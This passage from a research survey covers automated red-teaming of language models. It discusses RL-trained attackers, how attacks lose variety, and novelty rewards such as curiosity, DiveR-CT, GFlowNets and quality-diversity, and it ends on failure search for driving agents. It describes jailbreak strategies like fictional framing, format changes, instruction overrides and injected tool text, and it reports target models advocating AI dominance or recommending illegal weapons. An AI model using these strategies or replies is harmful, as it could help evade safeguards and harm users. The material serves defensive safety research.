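Perez and colleagues attacked a fixed target, but in co-training the target, or defender, also learns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a version of GRPO for this, called AdvGRPO. The two models take turns, each training for ten steps while the other stays frozen. The attacker's main reward is a score $\mathcal{A}$, from 0 to 1, for how fully the defender's answer meets the harmful request. The defender earns $1-\mathcal{A}$ on harmful requests and a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless ones, so it can't maximize its reward by refusing everything. The attacker trains alone first, because a defender that faces only weak attacks quickly dominates and has little left to learn.

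Co-training reduced a small defender's rate of harmful answers from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that people had written to get round a model's training to refuse, the rate fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender had trained against too narrow a range of attacks. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a defender against more varied attacks.

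The researchers compared three attackers: one trained with ordinary GRPO, one with a randomness bonus modelled on *PISmith*'s, and one with a method that holds randomness steady. Each wrote eight attacks for every test request. The ordinary attacker nearly always presented the request as part of a piece of fiction and varied only the phrasing. The bonus produced more varied settings but the same basic approach, and it lowered the success rate from 84 to 73 per cent. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. Holding randomness steady changed very little.

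These remedies act on the choice of each word, and a model can vary its wording considerably while still writing a story every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that restoring variety probably requires a reward based on strategy or meaning. However, this comparison doesn't show how much variety training had removed, because it didn't include an untrained attacker, or whether co-training has the same effect, because it used a fixed defender.

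### How Tava measured the loss

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, filled both gaps. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both small models with public weights. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, the defender answered, and a third model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Tava then updated the attacker with GRPO. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on up to 64 of the successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to its harmful answer. It also trained on answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs had 12 of these rounds. The attacker's reward depended only on success, and its instructions didn't suggest any strategies.

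To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other harmful requests, or behaviours, before training and after every update. A sentence encoder turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar embeddings for texts of similar meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

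Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares the trained attacker's spread with the untrained attacker's:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between pairs of attacks on behaviour $b$ after $u$ updates, and $d_b(0)$ is the same average before training. Suppose the untrained attacker writes three attacks on one behaviour, and the distances between them are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.3. On a second behaviour the average distance is 0.1. After training, the two averages are 0.12 and 0.1. The ADR is (0.12 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.55, so the total of the averages has fallen by 45 per cent, all of it on the first behaviour.

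Comparing attacks only within a behaviour keeps differences of topic from counting as variety. But ADR is an average distance, so it can be high even when some attacks are near-duplicates. DvD's determinant was meant to fix this weakness.

### Three runs

Tava decided before training that an attacker would count as narrowed if its ADR, including the whole 95 per cent confidence interval, was below 0.75 and its success rate had risen by at least ten percentage points. The second condition rules out an attacker that repeats itself because training has broken it. Success means the attacker's first attempt at a behaviour worked against the original, untrained defender.

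| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Confidence interval after round 12 | 0.57–0.70 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

None of the runs met the standard at round 4 or round 8, although Run 1 came very close at round 8, when the top of its interval was 0.754. All three met it at round 12. After the last update, the spread had fallen on at least 22 of the 25 behaviours that Tava could compare.

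The attackers became more varied before they narrowed. In Run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after a single update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Tava doesn't explain the rise, but training may have first broken the attacker's original habits and only later settled on new ones. After round 4, Run 1's attacker succeeded on 42 per cent of its first attempts and was still as varied as at the start. A tester could therefore use several versions of the attacker, saved at different points in training, instead of only the last.

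These ups and downs also make the final figures less certain. In Run 1, ADR fell to 0.66, recovered to 0.83 two updates later, and then fell again. Tava stopped at round 12 partly for budget reasons, but only after seeing that the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75. Stopping a fluctuating measurement when it looks low tends to exaggerate the fall. Tava also set aside 380 further behaviours for a final test but never used them. However, the attacks written during training, on 96 different behaviours, showed a similar loss of about a third.

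### Longer attacks and fewer strategies

Part of the fall in ADR comes from attacks getting longer. Before training, pairs of long attacks already had closer embeddings than pairs of short ones, and the attacks in Runs 1 and 3 about doubled in length by the end. Tava therefore added a version of ADR that compares pairs of similar length, which gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 at round 12. The intervals were still below 1, so some narrowing remained, but each extended above 0.75, so none of the runs would have passed by that standard.

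The correction is rough because nearly all the later attacks in Runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest category, which has no upper limit. Run 2 is probably better evidence, because its attacks became only 16 per cent longer but lost as much variety as those in the other runs.

Embeddings may also miss the differences that matter most to a tester. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used other encoders, found that changing an attack's strategy altered its embedding much less than changing the harmful request did. ADR keeps the request fixed, but the remaining differences between embeddings may reflect wording as much as strategy.

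Tava also sorted the successful attacks by strategy, matching each one to the closest of seven short descriptions. At the start of training, the most common strategy was to ask for the harmful content in another format, such as a list or a translation. By the end it was to present the request as fiction or a hypothetical, which accounted for 63 per cent of successes across the three runs, up from 14 per cent in the first three updates. This strategy's share rose among short, medium and long attacks alike, so length doesn't explain the shift. But the labels come from the same encoder as ADR, so they aren't an independent check. An attack that combines two strategies also gets only one label.

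The runs also ended with different mixes of strategies. In Run 1, 79 per cent of the final successes used a fictional or hypothetical framing. In Run 3 only 32 per cent did, and three other strategies had substantial shares. Yet the two runs had almost the same ADR. This may be because Run 3's attacker settled on one approach for each behaviour, but different approaches for different behaviours. ADR would show that as a large loss, although a tester who ran the attacker on many behaviours would still see several strategies.

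A more basic limitation of ADR for testers is that it includes attacks that fail. Almost all of the untrained attacker's attacks failed, so most of the variety it lost was among attacks that didn't work. The trained attackers were narrower, but they still found more working examples of most strategies than they had at the start. Between the first three updates and the last three, changing the format fell from 53 to 16 per cent of successes, but total successes rose from 541 to 5,616, so the number using this strategy roughly tripled, from about 290 to 880. Successful attempts to override the defender's instructions also fell as a share of the total, but their number rose from about 90 to 430.

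The narrowing is still harmful. A tester who reads a random sample of 50 late successes from Run 1 will see about 40 with the same framing and may miss the rarest kinds. A defender that trains on a sample of successes has the same problem. The ordinary success measures don't reveal the narrowing either. By the end, all three runs had a perfect score, meaning that for every behaviour at least one of the eight attacks succeeded.

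### When the defender keeps up

Training the defender might prevent collapse, because a defender that learns to refuse the attacker's most common attack makes that attack succeed less often. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this with a system called Self-RedTeam. A single model plays both attacker and defender, and each role plans its moves in reasoning that the other can't see. For comparison, they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics.

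Against the fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of the attacks used one tactic, while with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The attacks were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 4.6 tactics with self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender. The attacker that faced the fixed defender also drifted away from its assignments and often failed to preserve the intent of the request it was supposed to rewrite.

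Tava's attackers narrowed even though their defender was learning, perhaps because it didn't keep up with them. Their success against the current defender rose from about 4 to 40 per cent, so the strategies they favoured kept working. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved. But a changing defender isn't enough by itself to keep attacks varied. When the Self-RedTeam model played both roles without private reasoning, its attacks were even less varied than those of the attacker with a fixed target.

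The two experiments also used different models, training methods and measures, so this explanation is only a guess. Testing it would require training Tava's attacker against a frozen defender and against one that learns faster. Tava did neither. The experiment shows that an attacker can become much more successful while losing over a third of its spread, but because Tava didn't try a reward for novelty, we can't tell how much of that loss repulsion would prevent.

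## Rewarding an attacker for new kinds of attack

Tava's attackers earned a reward only for success, and their attacks became less varied as they learned. An obvious remedy is to reward novelty too. Most researchers who have tried this train a single attacker and reward it for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. Fewer train several attackers to differ from one another, the approach Hedayatian and colleagues took with robots and language models.

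### One attacker and its own history

The best-known method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, dates from 2024. Zhang-Wei Hong, who had also led the 2018 research on agents that move away from their own recent policies, led the work. The new method compares attack prompts instead of policies. If the attacker writes a prompt $x$ and the target replies $y$, the reward is

$$R=-\beta_1 B_{\text{safe}}(x,y)-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}-\beta_3\log\pi(x)-\beta_4B_{\text{gibb}}(x)+\beta_5B_{\text{words}}(x)+\beta_6B_{\text{meaning}}(x),$$

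where each $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The first term rises as the reply becomes less safe. The second keeps the attacker close to the model it started from, the third rewards randomness, and the fourth penalises gibberish. The last two reward novelty. $B_{\text{words}}$ is high when the prompt shares few short runs of words with earlier prompts. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ is high when the prompt's embedding has a low average similarity to those of all earlier prompts.

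Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, point out that this average becomes less useful as the history grows. Suppose the history holds 1,000 attacks of one kind, and the attacker finds a new attack with a similarity of zero to all of them. A second copy of the new attack has an average similarity to the history of only 1/1,001. Even after 100 copies, the average for the next one is 0.09, so the attacker can keep repeating itself and still look novel. An average distance can likewise hide duplicates in a population of robots.

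DiveR-CT compares a new prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history. If it uses only the nearest one, the second copy of a prompt already has a similarity of 1 and gets the lowest possible novelty reward.

DiveR-CT also replaces the reward for making the target's replies as unsafe as possible with a threshold for their average score from a classifier. A reply that scores 0.96 is hardly a better find than one that scores 0.83, and the classifier is only a rough guide. The method adjusts the weight on success to meet the threshold, much as DOMiNO does with its floor on return. Once the attacks are unsafe enough, training can focus on novelty. Zhao and colleagues report more varied attacks than curiosity-driven red-teaming produced at similar success rates, and safer targets after training on those attacks. Against a better-defended target, the success rate of curiosity-driven red-teaming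 fell sharply because its weights were fixed.

### Varying the goal, then the style

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) split the problem into two steps. First, a language model produces a long and varied list of goals, each with a question for checking whether the target's reply meets that goal. Then a single attacker learns to achieve the goals. For each goal, it is given a weak example attack and gets a higher reward for staying close to that example. Because the examples are varied, this helps keep the attacks varied too.

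Different goals don't guarantee different methods. An attacker might ask for a satirical article every time and change only the crime it describes. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view. From the second attempt on, it earned a reward for difference:

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big).$$

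Here $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ is an earlier one, and $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is an embedding with the part that describes the goal removed. To remove that part, the program finds the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and subtracts those directions from each new attack's embedding.

Suppose an embedding has three numbers, the first two for the topic and the third for the style. Two satirical articles about different crimes might have embeddings (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Their cosine similarity is only 0.2, so the articles look very different. Removing the two topic numbers makes the embeddings identical.

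The attacker's total reward is the product of four terms, for success, closeness to the example, difference and length. The length term discourages long attacks, because an attacker can easily look more varied by adding arbitrary text. Multiplying the terms keeps the attacker from giving up on one aim to do well on another. Scores of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference have the same sum as scores of 0.5 for both, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

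Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers with each method to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, reward for difference | 0.38 | 86% |
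| Varied goals, reward for difference in style | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method recovered much of the variety that ordinary training destroyed, while keeping a high success rate. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it was trained on the style measure reported in the table. Results varied a lot between runs, especially for curiosity-driven red-teaming, whose success rate had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. Its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though the embeddings suggested some variety.

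These success rates come from a general classifier of unsafe content, which obscures a problem with the first step. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the specific goal, the success rate was 15 per cent for the attacker with varied goals and only 3 per cent for those that also had a reward for difference. The attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals and elicited whatever unsafe reply was easiest to get. The researchers attribute this to the success reward, which averaged the general classifier's score with the goal-specific one. The later attempts may have made the problem worse, since only the first attempt was rewarded for staying close to the example.

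The attacker followed its goals better in a second task, where it hid instructions in text that the target would read while using a tool. The goal-specific check was the only measure of success in this task. The full method succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for an untrained attacker, and its attacks were only modestly less varied in style (0.62 against 0.78).

### Filling a grid

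Another approach sorts attacks into labelled types. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies MAP-Elites to prompts. Its grid has a row for each category of harm and a column for each style of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. A language model rewrites stored attacks to suit other cells, and a judge decides which version to keep. The method doesn't train an attacker, so no policy can collapse, but the results depend on how well an unmodified model writes attacks.

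A small student project at Stanford in 2026 turned such a grid into a reward for PPO. The attacker and the target were both copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and the attacker had three turns of conversation in which to succeed. A classifier placed each conversation in one of 100 cells, formed by ten categories of harm and ten styles. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward was

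$$R=R_{\text{success}}+\alpha R_{\text{cov}},$$

where $R_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At first, $R_{\text{cov}}$ was 1 for the first success in a cell and 0 afterwards. The students then added repulsion from crowded cells. Once a cell had at least eight attempts and more than half of the latest eight had succeeded, every further visit made $R_{\text{cov}}$ equal to $-p$.

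With $\alpha$ and $p$ both at 0.5, the first success in a cell earns a reward of 1.5, a later success earns 1, and a success in a crowded cell earns 0.75. The attacker therefore still gains from repeating a reliable attack, but gains more from finding a new kind.

| Coverage weight $\alpha$ | Success, no penalty | Cells, no penalty | Success, penalty of 0.5 | Cells, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
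| 0 | 91.4% | 24 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 16 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 | 94.6% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 25 | 85.6% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 18 | 90.4% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 | 71.8% | 8 |

At a coverage weight of 0.5, the penalty raised the number of cells in which the attacker succeeded from 25 to 32, and the share of conversations in which it succeeded from 67.6 to 85.6 per cent. The attacker was also more reliable, with more than 70 per cent of its attempts working in 30 of the 32 cells, compared with 15 cells without the penalty.

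Training failed with larger penalties of 1 and 2, which left the attacker with success rates of 1.6 and 0.2 per cent. But a penalty of 4 gave a success rate of 67.6 per cent, with 18 cells. This is strange, because a success in a crowded cell loses the attacker a full point when the penalty is 4, but still earns it half a point when the penalty is 1.

The students conclude that repulsion works within a narrow range of strengths, and they consider the main differences too large to be chance. That seems too confident, since they ran each setting only once. Training collapsed completely even at a coverage weight of 0.1, where the penalty was weakest. The simplest explanation may be that this kind of training sometimes fails whatever the setting.

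The improvement also looks smaller when compared with the attacker that had no coverage reward. That attacker succeeded in 24 cells and had a higher success rate than the repelled attacker that succeeded in 32. An earlier version of it, saved after 300 of the 500 training conversations, succeeded in 30 cells, although only 57 per cent of its attempts worked. An appendix also lists 28 cells instead of 25 for the run with a coverage weight of 0.5 and no penalty, which would reduce the gain from repulsion to four cells.

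A bonus for first success can give disappointing results partly because the attacker receives it only once per cell, so it has little reason to keep a skill after using it. At a coverage weight of 0.5 without a penalty, the attacker succeeded in 39 cells at some point in training, but the finished version succeeded in only 25. With the penalty, the finished attacker succeeded in only three fewer cells than it had during training.

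### A reward that helped once and failed once

Larger experiments have also been unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained an attacker to pursue any goal a tester describes in ordinary language. Their best attacker raised the success rate from 34 to 85 per cent on the kinds of goal used in training and from 21 to 29 per cent on new kinds. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model.

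They then added a diversity reward. Before training, they collected attacks from the untrained model, and during training they rewarded the attacker for writing prompts with a low average similarity to this fixed set. In one setting, the attacker became more varied than the untrained model and more successful on new kinds of goal, though slightly less successful on familiar ones. In another setting, which had worked best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

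Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse, and lacked the computing power to try other weights or repeat the runs. They weighted the two rewards equally, and their appendix lists a reward of only 0.2 for a successful attack. If that figure is correct, an attacker could gain more by being different than by succeeding. This can't fully explain the collapse, though, because the appendix lists the same figure for the setting that worked.

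The form of the reward is also questionable, because the reference set never changes and an attacker could earn the full bonus by repeating one unusual attack. This doesn't seem to have happened in the successful run, where the attacks became less similar to one another. But when the researchers read the attacks, they couldn't identify any new features that the diversity reward had produced.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

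Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, avoid the need to compare attacks with one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the highest average reward, which an attacker can reach by repeating its best attack. A GFlowNet instead learns to produce each attack $y$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. If there were only four attacks, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the trained attacker would use the first three 30 per cent of the time each and the last one 10 per cent. Variety is part of the target that training aims for, so it needs no separate bonus.

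Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so earlier versions had to learn an estimate of $Z$, which made training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, removed it by comparing two attacks at a time. Their method minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2.$$

Both probabilities have the same $Z$, so it cancels. Suppose an agent in the room with two exits leaves by the left exit in 40 per cent of runs and by the right in 30 per cent. The rewards are equal, so the second logarithm is zero, and the loss is zero only when both exits are equally likely. Training therefore brings the two probabilities closer together, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would move them further apart.

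In practice, Kwon and colleagues ignore pairs of attacks with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise. Two equally good attacks are therefore not compared directly, but comparing each with weaker attacks can still bring them into balance.

They also reject prompts whose least likely words are too improbable, because the classifier sometimes gave gibberish a moderate score. Without any such restriction, the attackers found no successful attacks. In the component tests, an ordinary GFlowNet found 14 distinct successful attacks with the usual penalty for unlikely text and 67 with this filter instead. Adding pairwise comparison raised the number to 108, and also ignoring nearly equal rewards raised it to 121.

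In the main experiment, the attacker and the target were small models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Each method generated 1,024 attacks, and the researchers grouped the successful ones by the similarity of their embeddings. The table shows averages over three trials.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
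| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The curiosity reward cut PPO's successes by more than half and added practically no variety. Stable-GFlowNet found far more distinct attacks without losing effectiveness.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on how they grouped the attacks. They trained copies of the target to refuse one method's attacks and then tried another method's attacks on them. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time against a target trained on the earlier GFlowNet's attacks. The earlier GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03 per cent of the time against a target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. This is stronger evidence of variety, provided that the target did not learn to refuse almost everything.

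Sampling in proportion to reward, however, balances individual prompts rather than strategies. If one strategy has 1,000 effective wordings and another has ten, a perfect GFlowNet will use the first strategy 100 times as often. Zhao and colleagues object that these attackers start from collections of attacks written by people, and that the training gives them little incentive to search for kinds of attack missing from those collections.

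Other results have been more modest. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) raised an attacker's success rate from 8 to 79 per cent, while the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. This is better than the usual outcome, in which training makes attacks less varied, but they acknowledge that the attacks were still very similar.

### Several attackers

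No published study appears to have trained several language-model attackers at the same time, with each trained to behave differently from how the others currently behave. The closest examples either train attackers one after another or assign them different jobs.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, built up a population of attackers and a population of defenders. In each round, PPO trains a new attacker against a mixture of the existing defenders. The attacker maximises

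$$U(\pi_{\text{new}})+\tau\sum_i\sum_j D(\zeta_i,\zeta_j),$$

where $U$ is its success, $\zeta_i$ is an embedding of what attacker $i$ tends to write, and the sum covers the whole population, including the new member. The earlier attackers no longer change, so only the new attacker's distances from them matter.

Because the objective adds up the distances, a new attacker can copy one predecessor and still score well by being far from the rest. Ma and colleagues prove that the attackers and defenders approach an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, but the proof requires $\tau$, and therefore the repulsion, to shrink towards zero.

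*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) also describes training attackers one after another. Each new model gets a penalty for prompts that earlier ones found, producing a set of attackers instead of one. The researchers show that this procedure is a form of Frank-Wolfe optimisation, an established method that builds a solution by adding one component at a time.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained four attackers at once and assigned each a different share of 11 attack styles. With 14 categories of harm, this gave a grid of 154 cells. At each step, an attacker receives a category $c$ and a style $s$, and its reward for an attack $x$ that draws the reply $y$ is

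$$p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y).$$

The first two factors are the probabilities that judge models give to the requested category and style, and $r$ is how unsafe the reply is. An effective attack in the wrong style therefore receives little reward. Every 400 training steps, each attacker in turn is assigned whichever remaining style it already writes most often. Like repulsion, this turns small chance differences into specialisms, but without comparing the attackers with one another.

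Against Llama 3.1 8B, the four attackers filled 96 per cent of the grid, compared with 74 per cent for a single GFlowNet attacker and 40 per cent for Rainbow Teaming. A cell counts as filled even if its best attack fails, but the average score in the filled cells was about 0.7 for both the four attackers and the single GFlowNet attacker, so the attacks in the extra cells were not noticeably weaker.

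It is harder to tell how much of this came from having several attackers. In a simpler test, several attackers without assigned styles did better than one, and assigning styles improved on that. In a test on another target, increasing the number of attackers from two to eight raised coverage only from 96 to 98 per cent. These results suggest that assigning styles matters more than adding attackers, but they don't show whether repulsion would do better than assigning styles.

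### Words, embeddings and labels

All these methods depend on what they count as new. Suppose an attacker succeeds by putting a harmful request into the script of a play, then tries three more attacks. The first keeps the play but replaces nearly every word with a synonym. The second keeps the play but asks for help with a different crime. The third drops the play and has the user pretend to be an official, but reuses much of the original wording.

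A reward based on shared words would favour the synonyms, and one based on embeddings would probably favour the change of crime. A reward based on labels for attack style would count only the false official as new. That attack is also the most likely to test a different weakness, since the other two both rely on the target treating fiction as harmless.

An attacker trained on labels from one judge could learn to exploit quirks in how that judge assigns them, perhaps by adding a single misspelt word to an otherwise ordinary attack. Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the finished attacks to check for this. Their method's combined score for quality and coverage on Llama fell from 102 to 96, and the single GFlowNet's fell from 80 to 72, so their method's lead did not depend on the original judge.

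The second judge used the same list of styles, though, and an attacker gets no extra reward for inventing a style that isn't on the list. Kwon and colleagues say this is why Rainbow Teaming did poorly in their refusal test. After they trained a target to refuse Rainbow Teaming's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded against it 83 per cent of the time.

A list of attack styles can also divide one weakness into several types. Wang and colleagues count hypothetical questions and historical settings as separate styles, but a target might fail on both because it is less likely to refuse when the harm isn't happening now. Training the target to refuse one style and then testing it on the other would show whether the two failures share a cause.

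### Searching for kinds of ordinary question

A chatbot can also behave badly when nobody is attacking it. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, looked for categories of ordinary questions that tend to lead to bad replies, such as "the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles". Some users will probably ask a question in such a category and get a bad reply, whereas a single highly tuned prompt may never occur in real use.

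They trained one model to propose categories and another to write realistic questions within a category, using 1.4 million questions from public datasets. The target answers 16 questions from each category, and a reward model scores how badly the answers break a rule such as "the assistant should not be sexist". A filter can give the lowest score to questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, to focus the search on innocent ones.

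Rahn and colleagues tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that proposes categories, and leaves the question-writer unchanged so that the questions stay realistic. The second keeps the five questions that got the worst answers and uses a language model to identify what they have in common. It then drops some of the shared features, tests new questions, and repeats the process. This helps separate the features that cause the failure from those that happen to be present.

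Both methods did much better than sampling categories at random with the same budget of 102,400 questions. On a rule against advocating rule by AI, the worst category for Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with the other method and 2.9 with random sampling. The scale has no natural unit, but the replies were clearly bad. When users asked for a long-range forecast, Llama often predicted that AI would dominate humanity, and GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons to users who asked about useful items in prison.

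Neither method rewards a category for differing from those already found. The second settles on a category quickly, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 separate searches from different starting points and kept the best result. This is independent training applied to a search for failures. They measured how bad the worst category was, not how many different kinds of failure the searches found.

Even these categories may not correspond to separate causes. Several of the published examples ask for a list, often with a set number of items, on topics such as prison tools, funny names for women's courses, drawbacks of Paris, and business ideas in the grey market for cars. The models may run out of good answers and fill the remaining places with bad ones. If so, the apparently separate problems with crime, sexism and racism would partly be one failure mode. A developer could check this by asking the same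 questions without requesting a list.

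## Testing trained agents with varied scenarios and varied copies

Engineers who test simulated cars and robots, like chatbot testers, can keep finding the same kind of failure. They vary the situation instead of the prompt. A test scenario specifies details such as where a car starts and which parking spaces are occupied, and a program searches for scenarios in which the agent fails. Testers can also keep the scenarios fixed and train varied copies of the agent.

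### Searching for failures without running the agent

A well-trained agent seldom fails in randomly chosen scenarios, and every test in a simulator takes time. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, sped up the search for failures by using those that occurred during the agent's training. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on the training scenarios and their outcomes to estimate the probability that the agent will fail in a new scenario. INDAGO then alters scenarios to raise this estimate, concentrating on the features that affect it most, and runs the trained agent only in the scenarios with the highest estimates. It found 50 per cent more failures than an earlier method that generated many random scenarios and used the same kind of estimate to choose among them.

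One of the tested agents parks a car in a lot with 20 spaces. A scenario specifies the target space, the occupied spaces, and the car's starting position and direction. INDAGO doesn't allow another car in the target space, because no driver could park there. This rule, like the rationality requirement for cooperative partners, excludes failures from which testers would learn nothing about the agent.

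INDAGO looks only for likely failures, so many of its results can be alike. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a second aim. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, searches for scenarios $e$ that maximise both

$$s(e)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Div}(e,E_{\text{sel}}),$$

where $s(e)$ is the estimated probability of failure and $\mathrm{Div}$ is the distance from an archive $E_{\text{sel}}$ of scenarios already chosen. This is repulsion between tests instead of policies. Bartlett and colleagues tried two distances. One is the average distance to the archived scenarios, which can hide duplicates just as it does in a population of policies. The other compresses the scenarios to a few numbers, sorts them into clusters, and takes the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster.

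INDAGO-Nexus uses Pareto selection to keep failure probability and diversity as separate aims, whereas a diversity bonus would need a weight to combine them. Pareto selection discards a scenario only if another is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. Suppose four scenarios have failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and diversity scores of 1, 6, 4 and 7, respectively. The third is discarded because the second scores higher on both aims. The other three form the Pareto front because none of them scores higher than another on both.

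The search starts with 50 scenarios in which the agent failed during training. It combines and alters them for up to 50 generations, favouring those on the front. When the front stops improving, the program saves one scenario to the archive and starts again. It can save either the scenario with the highest failure probability, which is 0.9 in the example, or the "knee point", which best balances the two aims and is probably the scenario with 0.7 and 6.

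### Seven kinds of parking failure

Bartlett and colleagues ran both tools 50 times on each of three agents. The table gives the median number of unique failures. The INDAGO-Nexus figures use the average distance and the knee point.

| Agent | INDAGO-Nexus | INDAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking humanoid | 1 | 1 |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 | 3 |
| Parking car | 7 | 5 |

On the parking agent, INDAGO found more failures than the other tool (14.5 against 10) but fewer kinds of failure. A tester who counted only failures would therefore have chosen the tool that found less variety.

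The researchers grouped failures by what the agent did and counted each group as one unique failure. They recorded the position of each car over time, or the up-and-down movement of the humanoid, and used a standard clustering program to group similar recordings. The program added another group only if this improved the separation between groups by at least 20 per cent.

The driving results show why it helps to look at behaviour. The roads on which INDAGO's car failed were about as varied as those from INDAGO-Nexus, with scores of 62 and 57 on a measure of how evenly the failures spread across groups. But the car's behaviour on INDAGO's roads was only about half as varied, at 34 against 72, because different roads had often led to the same kind of crash.

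Grouping failures by similar behaviour doesn't necessarily group them by cause. A car that always turns too late might hit a parked car on the left in one test and on the right in another. The clustering program would probably count two unique failures, although one repair could fix both. The groups are also small. When ten failures fall into seven groups, at least four of the groups contain a single failure. The number of unique failures in the driving tests also varied a lot between runs, with the middle half of INDAGO-Nexus's runs covering a range of six.

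Adding a diversity aim helped in only some versions. On the parking agent, saving the scenario with the highest failure probability produced three or four unique failures, fewer than INDAGO found. On the driving agent, the same rule produced six unique failures and the knee point produced five or five and a half, although Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the knee point is consistently better.

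They also report that INDAGO-Nexus reaches its first failure sooner than INDAGO. This comparison is hard to trust because INDAGO's median times for parking and walking were 150.53 and 150.50, with almost no variation between runs. Two such different tasks are unlikely to take nearly the same time by chance, so these figures may reflect a fixed time limit.

In *EvoDrive*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to search for driving scenarios. They use Pareto selection to balance a scenario's power to cause failures against its realism, and warn that general-purpose agents left to themselves tend to reduce the two aims to a single score.

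### Two goals with the same reward

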